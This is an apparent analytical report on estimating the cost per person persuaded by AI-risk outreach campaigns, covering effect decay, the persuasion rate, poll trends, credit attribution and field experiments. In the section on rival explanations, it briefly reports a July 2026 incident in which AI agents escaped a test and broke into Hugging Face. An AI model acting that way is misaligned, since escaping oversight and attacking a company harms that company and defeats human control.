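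Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive in every comparison except one, in which the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. They attribute its advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a campaign with a low cost per person persuaded may have persuaded many of those people with false claims.

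Better models do little to reduce the main expense, which is recruitment. The median conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that such engagement is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to answer a survey. A nonprofit that runs a chatbot about AI risk should therefore count what it spends to bring each visitor to the site, and expect visitors who arrive on their own to behave differently from those who clicked on an advertisement.

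A person persuaded by a chatbot is not necessarily more likely to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations increased the signing of real petitions by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An evaluator who wants a cost per signature therefore has to measure signatures, rather than multiply the cost per person persuaded by a fixed number.

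### How quickly persuasion fades

How much of a persuasive effect remains depends on when the evaluator measures it. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, between 38% and 45% of the video's effect on support for the tuition policy remained after five weeks, depending on whether one uses the rounded figures in their text or those in their appendix. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues similarly found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month.

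The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These points don't measure the percentage of people who crossed a threshold, so they can't be used as the survey effect in the formula. The fraction of each effect that remained, about 14% for AI and 5% for humans, can still inform the share lasting.

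If an effect kept losing 60% of its strength every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The 14% suggests that persuasion fades fast at first and then much more slowly, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply the first month's rate of decay to the rest of the year, or assume that whatever survives a month is permanent.

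The right date for measuring persuasion depends on the campaign's purpose. A campaign to get people to write to legislators before a vote next week can use the immediate effect. A campaign to shift opinion over several years needs either a much later survey or reminders, which add to the cost.

### An illustration for AI risk

Suppose a nonprofit pays $9 per thousand impressions (an assumed price) for a short advertisement about extinction risk, and counts a person as persuaded if they hold the chosen view three months later. Nobody has published all the other figures needed to do this calculation for an AI-risk message, so this example uses survey-measured effects of advertisements on immigration and the minimum wage.

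| | Low-cost case | Central case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per exposure | 0.9 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Survey effect | 19 points | 13 points | 6 points |
| Real-world discount | 60% | 14% | 1% |
| Share lasting three months | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| Additional people persuaded per million exposures | 51,300 | 5,460 | 30 |
| Cost per additional person persuaded | 0.18 dollars | 1.65 dollars | 300 dollars |

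The 19-point effect comes from the 43-second immigration advertisement, and the 6-point effect comes from the minimum-wage advertisement. The low-cost case assumes that the effect stops fading after the fifth week. The high-cost case assumes that an advertisement's effect has faded as much by the third month as the effect of human persuaders had by the tenth. The central figure of 30% is a guess between the one-month and ten-month results.

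The low and high cases combine the most favourable and the least favourable values, so the truth probably lies well inside them. But the borrowed effects could all be wrong in the same direction. Tuition for undocumented students is a narrow policy that many people have never thought about, and a good story about one student may easily change their minds. Extinction is a stranger idea, and a half-minute advertisement may not make it believable. On the other hand, views on AI may be easier to change because, until recently, Americans had no party position to follow on it, as most do on immigration. If the survey effect of an AI-risk advertisement were only one point, the central estimate would rise from $1.65 to about $21.

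### Why repeated impressions don't add up

The illustration also assumes that every impression reaches a new person. Platforms sell impressions, and one person may receive dozens of them. *A Social Media Campaign to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* evaluates a campaign in Nigeria that bought 58.3 million impressions through 245 sets of advertisements. The evaluators assumed that the audience of the largest set included everyone reached by the others, which gives 1.87 million people and about 31 impressions per person. If the audiences hadn't overlapped at all, the campaign would have reached about 24.5 million people, or about 2.4 impressions per person.

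Counting each impression as a new chance to persuade soon gives impossible results. In the low-cost case, one exposure persuades 5.13% of people, so 31 exposures would persuade 159% of them. People who have already changed their minds can't be persuaded again, and those who have ignored an advertisement ten times will probably ignore it the next time. If 31 impressions persuaded no more people than one, the central estimate would rise from $1.65 to $51 per additional person persuaded.

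Repetition may still be worth paying for. If ControlAI is right that people need many viewings to remember a message, a single impression might have less effect than the formula predicts and the fifth might have more. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see an advertisement once, three times or ten times over several weeks. The evaluator could then divide each series' total cost by its total effect. Without such a test, it is safer to count people reached than impressions, and to state how many impressions each person received.

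### Production costs and the next person

The price of an impression doesn't include the cost of making the advertisement. If the nonprofit spends 10,000 dollars on production, and each impression reaches a new person as in the central case, the cost per additional person persuaded is about 20 dollars after 100,000 impressions, 3.48 dollars after a million and 1.83 dollars after ten million. A small campaign can therefore look inefficient only because its production cost is spread over fewer people. Donors should include the 10,000 dollars when deciding whether to commission an advertisement, but not when deciding whether to show a finished one to more people, because by then they can't get the money back.

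Testing the message is another fixed cost. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* compares imaginary health campaigns with and without a test, assuming a budget of 105,000 dollars and a cost of 1,000 dollars to produce one message. A campaign that spent 25,000 dollars recruiting people for an experiment would have 80,000 left. To break even, it would have to find a message at least 31% more effective than the one it would otherwise have used. Even if the experiment falls short of that, it gives the campaign a survey effect to put in the formula, which the campaign would otherwise lack.

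As a campaign grows, production costs matter less, but each further exposure usually costs more. Suppose the second million impressions cost $12 per thousand, and half of them go to people who have already seen the advertisement and don't respond to it again. The second million persuades 2,730 people at $4.40 each, but the average over both rounds, excluding production, is only $2.56.

Cheap sources of people can also run out. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States when Chen and colleagues made their estimate. Paying all of them to talk to a chatbot would persuade about 5,500 people, and after that the price of 48 dollars would no longer be available. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. Even if the advertising were only 1% as effective per person as the chatbot, it would persuade 21,000 people.

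An older study of health campaigns shows that the cost per person persuaded can depend heavily on reach. *The Cost-Effectiveness of 1% Or Less Media Campaigns Promoting Low-Fat Milk Consumption* reports that local campaigns cost similar amounts, from 43,000 to 61,000 dollars, but the cost per person who switched to low-fat milk ranged from 0.57 to 11.85 dollars. The campaign with the lowest cost per switch spent about 10 cents per person exposed, and the one with the highest spent 2.27 dollars. Dividing the cost per person exposed by the cost per switch implies that nearly a fifth of the people exposed switched in both places, so almost all of the twentyfold difference came from how many people each campaign reached. Milk drinkers could act on the message at their next shopping trip, and such high rates are unlikely for beliefs about extinction.

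### The persuasion rate

Economists often report a different number, the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used to compare studies of advertising, news and political campaigns. It estimates what percentage of the people who receive a message and don't already hold the view come to hold it:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced

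Dividing by the difference in exposure corrects for people who were supposed to see a message and didn't, or who saw it when they weren't supposed to. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) includes an example in which the share of Italians not voting for Silvio Berlusconi's coalition rose by 5.6 points where exposure was 60 points higher. Of these people, 54% would otherwise have voted for the coalition. Dividing 0.056 by 0.6 and then by 0.54 gives a persuasion rate of about 17%.

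The persuasion rate helps when an evaluator applies an effect measured in one audience to another. Suppose an advertisement raises agreement by 5 percentage points in an audience where 30% already agree. It has persuaded 5 of every 70 people who didn't agree, or about 7%. About 27% of American voters already call extinction from AI likely, so the same rate would add about 5 points on that question. On safety standards for AI, which 86% of Americans already support, it would add about one point, and each additional supporter would cost about five times as much. Even one point may be optimistic, because the remaining 14% are probably harder to persuade than people who have never considered the question.

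Using the persuasion rate instead of the treatment effect in the cost formula underestimates the cost per additional person persuaded, because campaigns pay to reach everybody, including people who already agree. In the safety-standards example, using 7% instead of one percentage point would give one-seventh of the true cost.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines the true persuasion rate as the probability that a person acts after seeing the message, given that she wouldn't have acted without it, and finds that the usual calculation often overstates this rate. In the Italian example, the first division describes only people whose exposure changed, but the 54% describes everybody. If those two groups differ, the resulting 17% isn't the persuasion rate of any real group. Randomly assigning people to a message and making sure they see it avoids this mismatch.

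### When the effect may be near zero

Random error in the survey effect causes much more trouble when the effect is in the denominator. Chen and colleagues also asked whether undocumented immigrants should receive government help to pay for college. Five weeks after the video, support was 3.4 points higher than in the placebo group, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 7.1. At 50 dollars per thousand impressions and a 1% discount, a gain of 7.1 points means a cost of 70 dollars per additional person persuaded. As the effect approaches zero, that cost rises without limit, and below zero it is undefined because the video reduces support.

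Averaging the cost per person persuaded across simulated effects fails when the effect could be close to zero. Many evaluators handle uncertainty this way, using a spreadsheet to draw thousands of possible effects and calculate the cost for each. A draw of 0.01 points gives a cost of 50,000 dollars, and a draw of minus 0.01 gives minus 50,000. The average therefore depends on which draws land closest to zero, and more draws won't make it settle. A few negative draws can even make a campaign that might backfire look cheaper than one that is certain to work.

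The remedy is to average the number of people persuaded first, then divide the cost by that average. For the college-aid question, $1,000 buys 20,000 impressions and persuades about seven people, with a range from losing one to gaining 14. A range for the number of people persuaded still makes sense when it includes zero.

Averaging prices is also misleading in the AI-risk illustration, even though none of its cases is negative. Suppose a funder gives the low-cost and high-cost cases a 25% chance each and the central case 50%. Averaging the three prices gives $76 per person persuaded. Averaging the number of people persuaded gives about 15,600 per million exposures, or $0.58 each. The second figure is the relevant one for a funder who wants to know how many people a given budget can be expected to persuade, but it depends heavily on the low-cost case. If she gives that case only a 5% chance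 and the central case 70%, the figure rises to $1.41. She should see the separate cases as well as the average, because under either set of probabilities there is a 25% chance that a million exposures will persuade only about 30 people.

### Estimates for AI risk

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI-risk outreach that includes every term in the formula. Abramovitch's ranking doesn't measure changed beliefs, the Existential Risk Observatory's research and the Harvard study had no comparison group, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines were not designed to estimate the cost of a campaign.

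A nonprofit could fill most of these gaps with its own invoices, a randomised test of its advertisement and a follow-up after three months. It would still have to guess the real-world discount. The only figures here for that discount are twelve experts' opinions about an immigration video. If the illustration's other inputs stay at their central values, changing the discount from 60% to 1% raises the cost from 38 cents to 23 dollars per additional person persuaded.

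## Why a rise in public concern cannot simply be credited to a campaign

Public concern about AI can rise for many reasons, so a rise during a nonprofit's campaign doesn't show that the campaign caused it. A nonprofit that can't afford a randomised trial may still divide its spending by the number of people who, according to national polls, changed their minds while its campaign ran. This avoids having to guess how much smaller an effect measured in a trial would be in the real world, but every other group that campaigned in the same months can count the same people.

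### From 7% to 34%

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It says it recruits 300 adults through Prolific, and it counts them as aware of existential risk ("xrisk") from AI if their list includes AI, robots or computers. It reports the results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

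| Survey | Share naming AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 3.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 4.8 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 5.4 points |

The Observatory gives no month for the last survey. Its post was online by 30 August 2026 and mentions "the rogue AI summer", so the survey probably took place in July or August.

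The margins in the table come from the standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the latest survey, p is 0.34 and n is 300, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a margin of 5.4. A change between two surveys includes the errors of both. Combining 2.7 with the 2.5 points for December 2025 gives √(2.7² + 2.5²), or about 3.7, so the rise is ten points with a margin of about seven. If awareness hadn't changed, two surveys of this size would differ by ten points or more less than 1% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

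The formula assumes a random sample of adults, but Prolific's users are volunteers who lean liberal. This probably matters more now than in 2023, because YouGov has since found a 19-point rise in concern among liberals and almost none among conservatives. A sample with too many liberals would exaggerate the national rise even if the share of liberals stayed the same. The first two readings also match results from the Observatory's message tests, and the earlier of those tests included Dutch adults. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take its questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

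The rise may also be speeding up, though the evidence for this is weaker. Awareness grew by nine points in the 20 months before December 2025 (about 0.45 points a month) and by ten in the roughly eight months after (about 1.25 points a month). But the difference between those rates, 0.8 points a month, has a margin of error of about 1.1. If the December 2025 survey happened to slightly undercount the people who named AI, the earlier rise would look slower than it was and the later one faster.

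### What larger polls found

Larger polls from 2025 and 2026 show less movement, although they asked different questions. YouGov asked about 1,100 Americans at a time whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. The share expecting positive effects was 32% in August 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), 26% in January 2026 (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) and 31% around the start of April (*AI*, 2026). Chance can easily produce a gap of about five points between polls of this size. A campaign to make people warier of AI could have appeared to lower the positive share by six points if it ran from August to January, but would have seemed to backfire if it ran from January to April.

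The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. By September the share was 53%, which the poll described as little changed since March. At least on this measure, general hostility to AI stayed level during the months when the Observatory recorded its largest rise. Both results can be true, because a person can start to see AI as an extinction threat without changing her mind about whether it helps her in daily life.

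Concern that AI could end the human race fell for a while, over roughly the same period that the Observatory's measure was rising. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found 46% of Americans concerned in April 2023 and 43% that November. A survey in late 2024, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, put the figure at 36%. Few comparable long-run series can help explain the difference because most surveys about AI are snapshots, as Our World in Data notes.

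### Rival explanations for the rise

The Observatory's author says he personally feels that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", with the media attention it got, may have caused the ten-point rise. The Observatory does its own outreach and could have claimed credit for some of that rise.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an obvious possible cause of the rise. A story about AI systems escaping a test and attacking a company is much closer to the idea of extinction than one about chatbots making mistakes. In discussing its own poll from just before that summer, The Argument had warned that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. One of the pollsters feared that it would take a crisis to make voters care. Another compared the issue to abortion, where polls didn't reveal how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until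 the Supreme Court had overturned it. But the Observatory has published no reading between December and the summer, so nobody knows how much of the rise came before July. More capable models appeared throughout those months and could have raised awareness without any break-in.

Warnings from company leaders and staff go back years, but some of the most prominent came too late to explain the 34%, which comes from a survey finished by August. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on Politico's poll, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both raised safety concerns in the days around the poll's interviews in mid-September. The Anthropic researcher also resigned that month. These events may have influenced the September polls.

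Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a weak candidate because it came out in September 2025. Its launch could have contributed to the 24% in December, but only later readers and Soares's continuing tour could have added to the rise after that. Films sometimes have large effects. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive killer whales, made the public care more about their subjects. *The AI Doc* may have done the same, but we can't tell from the number of trailer views.

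Worry about jobs was already widespread. In August 2025, a separate YouGov poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and in April 2026 YouGov found that 64% expected fewer jobs overall. Personal worry seems to have grown more. The share who were not concerned about losing their job or hours to AI was 72% in the late-2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs and 55% among employed people in YouGov's April 2026 poll, though the earlier figure may include people without jobs. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear of losing a job might make someone more likely to name AI as a threat to humanity, or general pessimism about AI might produce both answers.

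Party politics may also have played a part. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to pick likely causes of extinction from a list, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose robots or AI, a gap that could be due to chance. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, so the two results can't be read as a trend. But Democrats have become more worried about AI's environmental effects. An Associated Press poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* found about two-thirds of them highly concerned, up from about half in 2025. Advertisements about extinction are unlikely to have made people worry about data centres' water supply. If Democrats have turned against AI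 in general, some will name it as an extinction threat whether or not they have seen any outreach on the subject.

The AI industry's advertising could have pushed the figure either way. Advertisements for chatbots keep AI in people's minds, which might lead them to name it when a survey asks for three threats. Reassuring messages might have the opposite effect. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the industry's allies set up political groups to elect opponents of AI regulation, and these groups might also have lowered the figure. If such messages lowered concern, awareness would have risen by more than ten points without them, and outreach might have achieved more than the trend suggests.

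Finally, several outreach efforts overlapped. In the first months of 2026, the Future of Life Institute was advertising nationally, the Frame Fellows were posting videos, and ControlAI was sponsoring videos by other people.

### The arithmetic of false credit

The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so a ten-point rise represents about 26 million people. Suppose a nonprofit spent $5 million on advertising between December and the summer and claimed credit for all of them. It would report a cost of 19 cents per person persuaded. If four other nonprofits spent the same and made the same claim, the five would together report persuading 130 million people, five times the number who changed their answer. Even if the five together had caused the whole rise, their average cost would be 96 cents per person.

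The Observatory's surveys are equally consistent with every row of this table.

| Share of the rise that the campaign caused | Additional people persuaded | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 26 million | 0.19 dollars |
| A tenth | 2.6 million | 1.92 dollars |
| A hundredth | 260,000 | 19.23 dollars |
| None | 0 | Undefined |

The earlier illustration for AI risk gives a rough idea of which rows are plausible. At 9 dollars per thousand impressions, 5 million dollars buys about 556 million, or two for every adult in the country. In the central case, the campaign would raise the national figure by about half a point if the second viewing added nothing, and by 1.2 points if it worked as well as the first. The campaign would produce the full ten-point rise only in the low-cost case, where every input is at its most favourable, and only if the second viewing worked as well as the first.

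National surveys are also far too small to detect what most campaigns could achieve. The Observatory would need about 21,000 people in each survey, instead of 300, to reliably detect a rise of 1.2 points from 24%. The hypothetical 10,000-dollar video could be excellent value, but the 400 additional people it persuaded would move the national figure by less than a thousandth of a point, which no poll could detect.

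### How campaigns come to claim too much

A rise in public concern during a campaign may have another cause, though people readily infer cause from timing. In 2016, 5% of Britons picked robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the figure then jumped. In 2023, ChatGPT caught the public's attention, and senior figures in the field signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The timing of the jump is equally consistent with an effect of the statement and an effect of ChatGPT's fame.

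Trippenbach and colleagues considered the same statement and drew the opposite conclusion. They found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after its release, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in late August 2025. They infer that the suicide stories engaged the public and the extinction warnings didn't. This inference also relies on timing. People can change their minds without searching for anything, and flat search interest doesn't prove that a campaign failed, because interest might have fallen without it.

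A poll published after a campaign event may record opinions from before it. Common Dreams noted that Politico's poll came out a day after the assembly on AI in Washington, but the interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, so nearly all of them took place before the assembly could have influenced anyone. Evaluators should therefore compare a campaign's timing with the dates of the interviews rather than the date of publication.

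Campaigns also tend to start when interest is already rising, because that is when donors give money and creators choose the subject. A before-and-after survey will then include a rise that was already under way. The evaluator could subtract the earlier trend, but that assumes the trend would have continued unchanged, which is hard to believe for a year that included the Hugging Face break-in. A campaign that starts just after a scare has the opposite problem. As public attention fades, the campaign may slow the decline in concern and still appear to have reduced it.

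Another common method is to ask people whether they saw the campaign, then compare those who did with those who didn't. But the two groups probably differed beforehand. In April 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. Suppose that a video has no effect, that 80% of its viewers are frequent users and 20% never use AI, and that the proportions are reversed among everyone else. About 58% of viewers and 42% of non-viewers would be concerned, so the video would seem to have raised concern by 16 points. The evaluator can correct for AI use by comparing viewers with non-viewers who use AI equally often, but can't correct for a trait that the survey didn't ask about, such as a taste for frightening videos.

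News coverage is a harder problem because it both causes outreach and results from it. The break-in made headlines and also gave creators a reason to make videos, so an evaluator of the videos should remove the influence of those headlines, or the videos will get credit for the headlines' effect on public concern. But an open letter is often meant to produce headlines, and removing their influence would erase much of what the letter achieved. A single count of newspaper articles mixes the two kinds of coverage. An evaluator could sort the articles by whether they mention the campaign, but this could miss some of the letter's effect, because an editor might have run a story about the break-in partly because the letter had made the subject seem important.

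Asking people directly what persuaded them does not solve this problem, because someone whose view shifted over a year of headlines, conversations and videos has no record of what each contributed. She is likely to name the most vivid source, the most recent one, or the one whose logo is at the top of the survey. If she can choose several, a film, a book and an advertisement will each get full credit for persuading her. Researchers can test people's memory of seeing an advertisement by also asking about one that never ran. If 10% of people claim to remember the fake, the figure for the real one needs a similar adjustment. Researchers have no such check for memories of being persuaded. Individual testimony is more useful when records can support it, for example when a legislator credits a book and the record shows that she said nothing about extinction before reading it and began to speak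 about it soon afterwards.

### When two campaigns help each other

Even without these errors, a campaign wouldn't always have a single correct share of the credit. Suppose a film explains the extinction argument and a series of advertisements reminds people of it. Each costs $100,000, and a well-designed experiment has established what happens with each alone, with both and with neither.

| What runs | Additional people persuaded |
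|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Film only | 10,000 |
| Advertisements only | 20,000 |
| Both | 60,000 |

Suppose a film and an advertising campaign, each costing 100,000 dollars, run at the same time, and 60,000 people change their minds. Without the film, only 20,000 would have done so, so the film's makers claim 40,000 people at 2.50 dollars each. Without the advertisements, only 10,000 would have done so, so the advertisers claim 50,000 at 2 dollars each. Both calculations use the counterfactual correctly, but the two claims add up to 90,000 people, 30,000 more than actually changed their minds. Together, the film and the advertisements cost 3.33 dollars per person.

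The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each party a share of the total equal to the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. The film adds 10,000 if it comes first and 40,000 if it comes second, which averages 25,000. The advertisements add 20,000 if they come first and 50,000 if they come second, which averages 35,000. These shares do sum to 60,000, and the cost per person is 4 dollars for the film and 2.86 dollars for the advertisements.

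That division is useful for public reports because it counts nobody twice, but it doesn't suit every decision. A donor who knows that the advertisements will run anyway and is deciding whether to pay for the film should use the 40,000. A donor deciding whether to fund both should use the 60,000 and the full 200,000 dollars. Two donors who decide separately can overspend. If each would pay up to 3 dollars per person, one would give as much as 120,000 dollars for the film and the other as much as 150,000 for the advertisements. Together they could spend 270,000 dollars on 60,000 people, or 4.50 dollars per person, which is more than either is willing to pay. They can prevent this by sharing their budgets and agreeing on a joint limit.

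When campaigns overlap, the same reasoning gives too little credit. Suppose the film alone would have persuaded 20,000 people and the advertisements alone 30,000, but many of these are the same people, so both together persuade only 35,000. Removing the film would lose 5,000 people, and removing the advertisements would lose 15,000. Either campaign alone would have persuaded the remaining 15,000, so neither gets credit for them.

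News events can also reinforce a campaign or make it redundant. Someone who had already heard the argument for extinction risk from the campaign might take the Hugging Face break-in as confirmation, while someone who hadn't might see an ordinary hacking story. Since the break-in would have happened without the campaign, the campaign can fairly count the first person as persuaded. But a donor shouldn't expect the next campaign to do as well unless she also expects another break-in. The break-in might equally have persuaded many of the campaign's converts by itself. If the campaign persuaded someone in March who would otherwise have changed her mind in July, it added only four months of concern.

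### What trend data can show

Trends are good evidence that opinion has changed, as long as the question, the sample and the coding stay the same. They can also rule out explanations. The dates, for example, show that September's warnings did not cause the 34%. A campaign can also use trends to estimate how many people are left to persuade, and to get the starting share it needs to calculate a sample size.

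Comparing groups can also help identify the cause. If a campaign advertised only to conservatives and concern rose almost entirely among liberals, the campaign is unlikely to have caused the rise. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain after the September warnings. If concern rises by similar amounts in countries where a campaign spent nothing, a shared cause such as the news is more likely, though online videos cross borders and make this comparison less reliable.

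Larger and more frequent surveys would make the Observatory's series more informative. Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 5,119 respondents, a sample size that would give the 34% a margin of error of about 1.3 points before any allowance for weighting, instead of 5.4. Monthly surveys would have shown whether awareness was climbing steadily through the spring or jumped in July. They still couldn't separate the effects of two events in the same month. To do that, an evaluator needs people or places that the campaign deliberately left out.

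Until a nonprofit has such a comparison, it can report the trend and its activity side by side. It might write that awareness rose from 24% to 34% between December and the summer, that its advertisements ran from February to May, and that it doesn't know how much they contributed to the rise. It should not report a cost per additional person persuaded.

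## Field tests that isolate a campaign's effect

A nonprofit can create the comparison group that national polls lack by randomly choosing, before its campaign starts, some people or places that won't see it. People in such a field test encounter the message in ordinary life, so the result already reflects their inattention, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess how much to discount it for real-world conditions. Political scientists have run most of these tests, usually during elections.

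### Holdout groups on advertising platforms

A holdout group is a random set of people whom a campaign deliberately keeps from seeing its advertisements. On a platform such as Facebook, the test has four steps:

1. The campaign lists the people it wants to reach and randomly sets some of them aside.
2. It uploads the other names. The platform matches as many as it can to accounts and shows them the advertisements.
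3. Researchers later survey both groups, or look them up in public records.
4. They compare everyone on the two lists, including people whom the platform never matched. Dividing the difference by the share of people reached then gives the effect on those people.

Comparing only the matched people with the whole holdout group would be a mistake, because people Facebook can match probably differ from those it can't.

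During the 2020 American election, Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent 8.9 million dollars over eight months on advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five states. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, used official records to compare turnout among 1.71 million targeted voters and 288,000 in a holdout group. Facebook matched about 60% of the targeted voters, who received an average of 754 impressions each. Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the targeted group, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.30 points to a rise of 0.17. If turnout had risen by 0.17 points among all 3.3 million eligible voters, the campaign would have added about 5,600 voters at nearly 1,600 dollars each.

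That price is a poor measure of the campaign's success, because the campaign mainly aimed to change how people voted. Ballots are secret, so the records couldn't show whether it did. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, which suggests the advertisements had some influence. However, the researchers added this comparison to their plan after seeing early voting data, and the gap only just reached statistical significance.

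Acronym also nearly ruined the test by accident when it saved the names of the holdout group but not the full list of people it had targeted, and then changed its data systems. Aggarwal and colleagues could reconstruct the two groups only for a subset that excluded everyone over 55. A nonprofit should save both lists on the day it assigns people to the groups.

A holdout group costs little, because the campaign can spend the same money on other people. Measuring the effect costs more. Voting records cover millions of people cheaply, but no public record shows who believes that AI could cause extinction, so the campaign needs a survey. If 2% of people answer a survey invitation, getting 1,570 answers per group means inviting 78,500 people per group. The advertisements may also affect who answers. If people whom the campaign annoyed ignore the survey, the group that saw the advertisements will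 look more persuaded than it is. It is safer to recruit people through a general survey first and then randomly choose which respondents see the advertisements.

Comparing two advertisements on a platform creates another problem, because the platform's software selects who sees each one. It might show an advertisement about extinction mostly to young men and one about chatbots and children mostly to mothers. The results would reflect the audiences as well as the messages. The campaign can avoid this by splitting its own list of people in half, assigning one advertisement to each half, and comparing everyone in the two halves, whether or not they saw the advertisement.

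### Randomly chosen places

Television and billboards reach whole areas, so a campaign can't withhold them from chosen individuals, but it can randomly choose which areas to advertise in. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which Florida ZIP codes would receive Democratic-leaning advertisements on Facebook and Instagram during the 2018 elections. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, including over 100,000 times in full, but the effects were very small.

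Suppose a nonprofit advertises in 20 randomly chosen media markets (areas served by the same television stations), leaves 20 others alone, and surveys 500 people in each. If all 10,000 respondents in each group were independent, the test could reliably detect an effect of two points. But people in one market share local news, employers and politics, so their answers are somewhat alike. The effective sample is the number of independent respondents who would give the same precision:

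effective sample = km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of markets in a group, m is the number of respondents in each market, and ρ is the correlation between people in the same market. If ρ is 0.01, the denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or 5.99, so the effective sample is about 1,670 per group. By the earlier sample-size formula, the smallest effect the test has an 80% chance of detecting is √(3.92/1,670), or about five percentage points.

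Even a correlation of 0.01 means that, when half the population holds a view, the share who hold it in a given market typically differs from the national average by about five points. Surveying more people in the same markets doesn't remove those differences.

| Markets per group | Respondents per market | Effective sample per group | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1,670 | 4.8 points |
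| 20 | 5,000 | 1,960 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 5,025 | 2.8 points |

The first and last rows need the same number of interviews, which would cost 160,000 dollars at the earlier price of 8 dollars each, not including advertising. But the last row requires nearly every media market in the United States, so a nonprofit that wants more places may have to use smaller ones, such as ZIP codes.

Earlier measurements of the same people would help more than extra respondents. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, both for individuals and for market averages, the smallest detectable effect in the first row falls from 4.8 points to 3.5. Market averages may be more stable than that, because a city's level of worry probably changes slowly. If their correlation is 0.9, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 2.4 points. If ρ is 0.05 instead of 0.01, a test without earlier measurements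 could reliably detect only effects of about ten points or more, so the nonprofit should estimate ρ from existing polls before buying anything.

Even five points would be a large effect for an advertisement. In the AI-risk illustration, one exposure per person raised belief three months later by 5.1 points in the low-cost case and by about half a point in the central case. The geographic test could detect only the larger effect.

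Spillover makes the effect even harder to detect. Television signals cross market boundaries, commuters see billboards in other cities, and people share videos with relatives. If people in the control markets get a fifth as much exposure as people in the treated ones, a true effect of five points will look like four. Leaving a gap between treated and control areas reduces the problem for television and billboards, but not for anything people can forward. A sponsored video on a national YouTube channel can't be confined to 20 markets.

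### Staggered launches

A campaign that wants to advertise everywhere can still randomise the order in which places get the advertisements. Places where it hasn't started yet serve as the comparison. In the invented example below, the advertisements add two percentage points to the share of people who hold a view, but only while the advertisements run. A news story adds three points everywhere from the third week.

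| Markets | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising starts in week 2 | 20% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Advertising starts in week 3 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Advertising starts in week 4 | 20% | 20% | 23% | 25% |

In the second row, support rises by five points in the week the advertising starts. The third row had the same news that week but no advertising, so subtracting its 23% from the second row's 25% gives the correct effect of two points. Every market has the advertisements by week 4, which makes it easier to persuade a campaign manager to accept a staggered launch than a permanent holdout. But no comparison remains from then on, so a staggered launch is less suited to measuring effects that last for months. It also needs surveys throughout the launch.

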